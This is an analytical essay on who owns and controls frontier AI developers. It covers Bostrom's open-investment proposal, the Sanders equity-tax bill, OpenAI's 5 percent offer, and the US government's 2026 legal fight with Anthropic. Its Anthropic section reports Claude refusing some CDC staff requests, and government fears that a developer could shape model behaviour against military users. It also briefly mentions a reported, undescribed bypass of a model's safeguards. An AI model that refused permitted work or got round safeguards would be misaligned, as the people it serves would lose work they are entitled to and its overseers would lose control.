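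If every American owned an equal part of a national project and nobody else owned any, the Gini coefficient of ownership across the world's population would be about 0.96. The calculation uses a curve showing the cumulative share of the project that people own, ordered from the smallest holding to the largest. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people, then rises in a straight line to 100 percent. The region under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area.

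To estimate how unequal ownership would be under open investment, Bostrom starts from the Gini coefficient for the world's wealth, which is 0.889. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth. He therefore puts the coefficient for world shareholding at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is lower than his figure for the American project.

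That estimate is probably too low. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell, puts the coefficient for listed shares at well over 0.9 within the United States alone, and counting the billions of people elsewhere who own no shares would probably raise it. Milanovic and Ranaldi's *Capitalization of the World* (2026) reports a world coefficient of 0.94 for income from capital in 2020, down from 0.97 in 2000. Income from capital includes more than dividends, so these figures don't test the estimate directly, but they suggest Bostrom's gap could be very small or might not exist.

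Measuring the share held by the top 1 percent of humanity reverses the ranking. In the American project, the 1 percent with the largest holdings would own about 24 percent, because they would be roughly a quarter of all Americans, each with an equal share. Bostrom notes that the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth. Open investment would therefore reach more people than national ownership but leave more in the hands of a small group at the top. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could reasonably prefer national ownership, despite its higher Gini coefficient.

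The calculation also leaves out tax and prices. Bostrom expects both to favour open investment, since governments in many countries would tax shareholders' gains, and competing companies would pass some of their profits on to customers through lower prices. But he also says tax on the company itself would go mainly to its home country, and a state project could charge low prices too.

Bostrom applies the coefficients to both money and influence, but they are less informative about influence. Giving all Americans equal influence in the calculation assumes that voters would control a national project, which he doubts. Shareholders' influence is also often indirect, because fund managers vote on behalf of savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom likens this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians,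 but savers usually choose a fund for its costs and returns, and seldom for how it votes.

### Shares and votes

Bostrom's three share classes show how far ownership and control can separate. His votes per share are illustrative, and he doesn't give the number of shares, so the share counts in this table are invented for the example.

| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
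|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 billion | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| B | 10 | 10 million | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| C | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 47.6% |

If the company paid out $1 billion in profit, the Class C holders would receive about $1 million and the Class A holders about $989 million, but the two classes would have the same total number of votes. To win a vote, Class C would need the support of just over 5 percent of Class A. It might not need even that, because small shareholders often don't vote. If a tenth of the votes outside Class C went unused, Class C would have a majority on its own.

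The limit of 20 percent per country would do little about this if it applied to shares. A government that bought Class A shares up to the limit would have under 10 percent of the votes, while one that bought all of Class C would have nearly half the votes and still be far below the limit.

Bostrom writes that profits and votes should ideally both be spread widely. A company that gave most of its votes to founders would fall short of this ideal, but selling shares worldwide does not prevent that. In the example, the company could cut Class C to about 32 percent of the votes by selling another billion Class A shares. This would not work at Anthropic, where new shares cannot dilute the founders' majority.

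Even with equal votes, millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the gains from AGI by how much control each gives people. People who own voting shares directly can vote without going through the state, and they receive dividends wherever the company moves. But a democratically run state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than scattered shareholdings would.

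### Why Bostrom prefers it to a government project

Bostrom compares open investment with proposals modelled on three public projects, which are the Manhattan Project (the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs), CERN (the particle physics laboratory that European states run together) and Intelsat (a consortium of governments that built a satellite network). A main argument for open investment over all three is that it would be more practical, because company law and stock exchanges already exist, private investors would supply the money, and the people who run today's AI companies would resist a share sale less than a takeover.

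He also argues against a new Manhattan Project on the grounds that a company and a government can check each other, whereas a secret state programme has a single controller. Foreign governments with a stake in the American company might also feel less need to race or sabotage it. He admits that today this would not persuade rivals to give up their own projects.

Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI could be fairer between countries than a national project, but he expects it to be slow, and hard to protect from spies because its staff would come from all over the world. The Intelsat model is closer to his own proposal, because member governments invested and earned a return. Open investment would also admit private investors, and Bostrom wants rich and influential people to own shares because they would then have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Other countries might still find a project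 run by governments more legitimate, and with one they might lose less of their profits to American tax.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively takes the opposite view, favouring an international project over regulated private companies, mainly because a monopoly would leave more time to deal with dangers. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Companies and individuals could also buy shares in the project it proposes, but only governments could vote.

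### Objections

The most obvious worry is that a company would risk a catastrophe for a large enough profit. Bostrom answers that American law gives boards considerable freedom to weigh goals other than profit, and more if the company is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders also have to live in the world their company changes. That should make them careful about extinction, but it protects less against harms to other people, such as mass unemployment among workers who own no shares.

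Bostrom also relies on the host state to forbid what is too dangerous, but he accepts that regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. The company might then need regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives on its premises or a formal partnership with the state. Each of these steps would shift control from foreign shareholders to the host state, and Bostrom recognises that investors would want extra protection.

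Another objection is that the model would enrich founders and early investors who made a catastrophe more likely. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) attributes this view to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people afterwards for following the incentives of the time, and that governments could still raise taxes as long as they stopped well short of confiscation.

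Selling shares more widely does little to change who gains, because the price new buyers pay already reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Those buyers profit only if the company does better than that. By contrast, each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on the second day of trading, before their pledged donations.

Most poor people would be unable to buy shares. Even in the United States, 42 percent of people own no shares, Trammell writes, and small savers are shut out of AI companies that have not yet listed. Bostrom replies that the poor would have even less influence over an American state project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. That would help where those bodies had money and answered to the people they represented, but countries where many people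 would need this help often have little to invest.

The scheme also depends on the host state keeping its promises. Bostrom concedes that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than a weapons manufacturer, because it might make enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for lost jobs. By June 2026, both President Trump's MAGA wing and progressive Democrats such as Bernie Sanders were already backing some form of public stake in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). A compulsory transfer of shares is the kind of act Bostrom's pledges are meant to rule out.

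Critics say that the American government cannot make such a promise credible. According to Algon, Bostrom answers that investors still buy its bonds. The Fifth Amendment also protects shareholders, since it requires just compensation when the government takes private property. But if the government took AGI Corp and paid a fair price, it would honour the shareholders' property rights and still take away all their votes.

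Bostrom accepts that the host country, while respecting foreign investors' shares, might restrict sales of the most capable systems abroad on security grounds. He also accepts that countries such as China might therefore build their own, even if they owned part of the American company and trusted the United States to respect their shares.

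## A public shareholding: the Sanders bill and OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

Bostrom's plan requires the American government to promise that it will never force AI investors to give up their shares. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half their equity to a public fund. OpenAI was already discussing a much smaller, voluntary transfer with the Trump administration. Either transfer would make the public a part-owner, but only the bill would give the public many shareholder votes.

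### A tax paid in shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create a tax that companies pay in new shares instead of money. Each company would issue enough shares for the Treasury to hold 50 percent of every class of its stock, even if its charter limits how many it can issue. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company, so a founder's 10 percent stake would become 5 percent.

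The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts only if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year. The tax would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia and the big cloud companies as well as the frontier developers.

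Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI business. The new AI company could not run, own or finance any other kind of business, share directors or officers with one, or belong to a company that has one. Alphabet would have to separate Google's AI work from its search advertising. Microsoft, which sells office software and owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, apparently could not keep those shares. Large companies usually need a year or more for a split like this, but the tax would be due after 90 days even if they had not finished.

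A company that underpaid would owe a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 percent. If the Treasury collected the penalty in shares, the fund would hold a majority of the company's shares.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million people before the fund's running costs. Payments of that size would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. Congress would also have to approve the spending.

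It is less clear how the fund would get $350 billion in cash. The bill ties the payout to the fund's market value, regardless of company profits. The fund cannot be required to sell shares to make a payout, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year altogether. That is 5 percent of their total value, far more than fast-growing technology companies normally distribute. Frontier developers are also still raising money to pay for compute. The fund could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips and research.

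The payment would also rise and fall with the price of AI shares. Half of OpenAI was worth $426 billion at its March 2026 valuation, about 6 percent of the $7 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and cloud businesses. The government would pay nothing for its shares, and Sanders's office writes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. But if the shares lost half their value, the annual payment would also fall by half. Even the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue much more widely, has paid uneven dividends. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

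### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, including people who own no shares. Altman first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. President Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that his administration and OpenAI were in talks, and described the public as a future partner in AI's growth. Later that month, Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that Trump was still exploring government stakes in AI companies and expected them to make Americans rich.

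In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. If that fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would bring each American about $6 a year, and ten contributions of that size would bring about $62.

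Anthropic has supported related ideas without offering its own shares. The Sanders bill quotes the company's proposal for a state-owned fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" and spread the wealth from AI more fairly. A fund would need votes or some other power to do that shaping, so Anthropic's wording implies more public control than OpenAI's does. Anthropic has also argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). These personal investment accounts could give people capital without creating a public body that votes on their behalf.

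Neither plan has advanced far. Roll Call (2026) considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A source told Axios in July that OpenAI's talks were "very preliminary", and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Three months later, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a blog post critical of both plans, still treated a government stake in AI companies as an idea under discussion.

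### How many votes each plan would bring

Suppose outside investors hold 100 million shares in a company with one vote each, and the founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each. Each group has 100 million votes. Under the Sanders bill, the company would issue the fund 100 million new one-vote shares and 10 million new ten-vote shares. The fund would then have 200 million of the 400 million votes, or half.

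Suppose outside investors instead give the fund 5 percent of all the company's shares, which is 5.5 million shares. If each share carries one vote, the fund has 2.75 percent of the 200 million votes.

| Holder | Votes today | Votes under the bill | Votes after the 5 percent gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Outside investors | 50% | 25% | 47.25% |
| Public fund | 0% | 50% | 2.75% |

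With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. If even a few other shareholders failed to vote, however, the fund would have a majority of the votes cast, and it could probably elect most of the board. The bill would require it to elect as many directors as its shares allow.

A power to block would do less to stop the release of a dangerous model, because a chief executive can often go ahead without asking the board or the shareholders. If the fund's representatives held half the board seats, they could defeat a motion to approve a release but couldn't pass one to halt it, so the chief executive's decision would stand. To be sure of stopping a release, the fund would need a majority of directors, or a chief executive who expected the fund to get that majority.

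The bill also forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies compete. This rule is meant to stop the state from running the industry as a cartel. But Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a fund that voted for the same pause at OpenAI and Anthropic might break the rule. If it paused only one of them, the other could move ahead.

Special classes of stock complicate matters further. At Anthropic, where a single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, the bill would apparently require a second such share for the Treasury, but its text does not specify how the two holders would divide that voting power. At OpenAI, the fund might share the foundation's right to appoint directors. If OpenAI's voluntary gift consisted of ordinary shares, the foundation would keep that right to itself, and the public would own 5 percent of the company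 without being able to elect any directors.

### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for federal funding, much of it under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Axios reported in July 2026 that the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent since the deal, during a broad rally in chip stocks.

The stake gives the government little say over Intel, however. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most shareholder matters, where the public's shares therefore help protect the existing management. The government could also put pressure on Intel without the stake. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept the job.

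The US government has a golden share in US Steel but no economic stake. The Trump administration demanded the share as a condition of approving the sale of the whole company to Japan's Nippon Steel, which was completed in June 2025. US Steel now needs the consent of the President, or someone the President designates, to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut the investment that Nippon promised, or close certain plants early. The company's charter gives this power to Trump by name while he is in office. The government can also appoint one director.

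The government soon used this power. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Wall Street Journal, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive that the government would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company dropped the plan. That single share carries no right to profits, but it let the government change a management decision, which its 9.9 percent stake in Intel would not have allowed.

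A similar share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releasing a model or sending its weights abroad. It would cost investors little in dividends and could give the state more power over those decisions than half the ordinary votes would. But it would leave the veto with whoever was President, which Sanders tried to avoid by creating a commission. Neither Sanders nor OpenAI has proposed such a share.

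### Who would control the commission

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would choose each from a list and appoint them with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, an AI expert and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair, an expert in managing large funds and a privacy expert. The minority party's leaders would submit no lists, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. Senior minority-party members of the relevant committees would have to be consulted, but only for five of the seven seats.

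No party could have more than four commissioners. Commissioners would serve five-year terms. They could not own any part of an AI company the tax covers, and they would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill doesn't rank these goals. The directors it chose would have the same goals, even where these conflicted with shareholders' financial interests, and nobody could sue them for pursuing those goals. That protection would make it easier for a director to support an expensive delay, but a commission that wanted to avoid a delay could cite solvency just as easily.

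To keep the commission independent, the bill would let the President remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats without alleging any of these faults, telling them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued over her dismissal.

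On 29 June 2026, eleven days after Sanders published the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in the President's favour in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC members from dismissal.

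The ruling directly covers only the FTC, so it might not apply to Sanders's commission. The majority relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in federal court. The commission would vote shares, as a pension fund does, and would have none of these powers. The Court accepted that not every body Congress creates has executive power.

The arguments on the other side look stronger. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and would exist to make private companies serve goals that Congress had set. The Court also discussed the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed federal debt in the 1790s and so resembled Sanders's commission more closely than the FTC does. The Court concluded that the President could have removed the Sinking Fund commissioners.

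On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. A defender of the commission might cite those banks as a precedent, since the federal government owned a fifth of the shares in each, but the Court treated them differently because of their influence on monetary policy, which an AI fund would not have.

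If the Court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, it would probably leave the rest of the law in place, as it has in similar cases. The fund would still hold half the votes in every large AI company, and the President could dismiss commissioners over how they used those votes. The President would then have great influence over all these companies at once, even though the law was meant to stop a few executives from controlling AI.

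That influence would have limits, because the President could fill empty seats only from the congressional lists and the Senate could reject a nominee. But the bill sets no minimum number of commissioners for a decision, so a President might dismiss the members who disagreed and let the rest carry on. For commissions in general, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or more than a simple majority. A quorum would let the Senate stop a depleted commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, no party could decide alone. Either rule would make it harder for the commission to act quickly in an emergency.

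### Is it the public's to take?

Supporters of the bill argue mainly that AI companies built their products from other people's work. Developers trained their models on books, journalism, music, computer code and online conversations, mostly without asking or paying. The bill therefore treats AI as a public resource. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes Altman describing the models as trained on humanity's "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings".

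Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Oil under state land belonged to the state before anyone drilled for it, whereas private investors paid for AI companies' chips and staff. The argument from training data might justify a claim on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is harder to see why it would justify taking half of a chipmaker or a robotics firm. The people who wrote the training data also live all over the world, while only Americans would receive the payments.

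Opponents can also reasonably call the bill a seizure. Sanders has written it as a tax, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation does not apply to taxes. Shareholders would surely challenge that label in court, since ordinary taxes don't give the government half the votes in a company. Investors elsewhere would probably worry more about the precedent than the label, because once Congress had taken half of a company, they would find it hard to believe a promise that it would never take the rest.

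Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expected the bill to weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and drive them abroad. The bill includes a measure to deter companies from moving. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count as American if its managers remained mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. However, the bill exempts companies with substantial business in their new home country, and it would not stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

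Raising money by selling shares would also become more expensive. Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", but whenever a company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. Suppose the company in the earlier example is worth $22 billion after the tax, has 220 million shares at $100 each, and wants to raise $2.2 billion. Since every share it sells creates another for the fund, new investors will pay only $90 a share. After the sale the company is worth $24.2 billion. The fund's half has grown from $11 billion to $12.1 billion, while the original private shareholders' part has shrunk from $11 billion to $9.9 billion, so they have in effect given the fund half of the amount raised. Developers that need hundreds of billions of dollars for compute would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

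### An owner that also regulates

Both plans would give the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to restrain. DeHaven points out that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that a state with so much at stake would make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

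The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If a safety delay cut a developer's value by $10 billion, a fund with half the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with 5 percent would lose $500 million. Publicly owned utilities have long faced the same conflict. The government already has it to some degree with AI companies, because it taxes their profits at the 21 percent federal rate. A 5 percent shareholding would add a claim on about 4 percent of pre-tax profit, and the Sanders bill would add one on nearly 40 percent.

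If the aim is only to share profits, Congress could do so more simply by raising the corporate tax on AI companies by about 4 percentage points, which would collect roughly what a 5 percent stake would earn. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, prefers taxing the companies to owning them. One advantage of shares over a profits tax is that they gain value as soon as investors expect profits, even if the company goes years without making any.

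OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and the timing made some people suspicious. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The White House had influence over the release without owning any of the company, but a 5 percent stake would have given it a reason to approve the release sooner. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the stake's value would either rest on hype or fall far short of the damage AI might do.

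## The US government and Anthropic: state power over a private developer

The US government owns no part of Anthropic and appoints none of its directors. But in 2026 it barred the company from military work, threatened to compel it to supply the armed forces, and had it temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic refused the military's terms and sued, winning in one court and losing in another.

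### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

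The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

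In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

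Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about Claude's part in the operation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

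On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

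The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the President make companies give priority to defence orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their safety tests. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act implied that the government needed Claude, while the other threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep. By the Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the act, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. No court has therefore decided whether the act could force Anthropic to supply a model without its usual terms, or to retrain one.

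Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts and supply most of its compute. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

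### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Like any other customer, a government can refuse to buy a product, and Anthropic never disputed this. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that officials could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the Pentagon also wanted to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

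| | 2011 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Winner | Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

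According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. Both laws require the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation on 26 March, so the wider boycott lasted less than a month. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

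### Who can change a model the military is using

Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicted him. After delivering a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and the cloud companies have tested it.

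The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a future model. The California judge replied that many suppliers could hide something in a software update. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge thought Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She also ruled that open disagreement over a contract was not the covert sabotage described in the 2011 law. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

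Four weeks later, two of the three appeals judges reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one incident the government cited, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

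The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic can't use a back door to change a model after delivery, it will decide how each new version behaves. The military will need those versions, because it cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges accepted that the company acts "with noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law covers manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions, and that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough.

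The majority was right about the military's dependence on its supplier. Testing can show how a new model handles the tasks that testers try, but it can't rule out a refusal in a situation nobody thought of. But every AI developer shapes its models through training. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the secretary could probably choose any developer to exclude. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

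Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, because the 2018 law lists it alongside sabotage and malicious tampering. That reading would not include a contractor openly enforcing its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

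On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in other work.

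The dispute hurt Anthropic without forcing it to give way. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stayed in place. Investors still bought its shares readily in November. But the Pentagon's harshest measure never had time to work, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether a developer could survive losing every supplier and customer with military business.

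Other officials kept working with Anthropic throughout. On 4 March, the day the company received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed Claude Mythos Preview with Amodei, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, reportedly began using the model.

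### Decisions about release

The government's influence over model releases is less formal. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give officials access to a powerful new model for 30 days before its release. Officials test the model in secret and must keep the company's information confidential. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as "state access without formal state control", because participation is voluntary and the order rejects any system of licences or advance approval.

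Early access alone is not control by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, but several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before a major launch. A company that needs federal contracts, power for its data centres and permission to sell abroad has good reasons to cooperate, even when no law requires it.

The restriction on Fable 5 went further. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but officials gave no evidence or details. Press reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, alerted the officials. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The company has since restored access.

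The Cairo Review infers that the NSA, the Commerce Department and White House officials all took part in the restriction, but the details remain secret or disputed, and it is unclear who had the authority to order it. Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, so if the reports are right, one warning to officials gave it more influence over a release than its investment did.

This way of deciding is fast, which matters if a flaw is serious, but outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was real or hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Customers may also lose confidence in models that officials can withdraw without explanation. The Cairo Review predicts that some will turn to open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, which the US government cannot withdraw.

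In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that each had told the government first.

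The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Keeping a method secret concedes much less than giving an intelligence agency a say over which research goes ahead. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

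### Soft nationalisation, forecast and outcome

A 2024 forecast made soft nationalisation a common idea in AI governance. Its supporters expected the US government to add controls one at a time as AI became more important to national security. Officials might begin with reporting rules and inspectors, then approve large training runs, restrict who could buy access, or place people on company boards. They would take over the companies only as a last resort, because they could get most of what they wanted without the expense and legal trouble of ownership. Critics replied that a government truly frightened of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would find a way around those obstacles.

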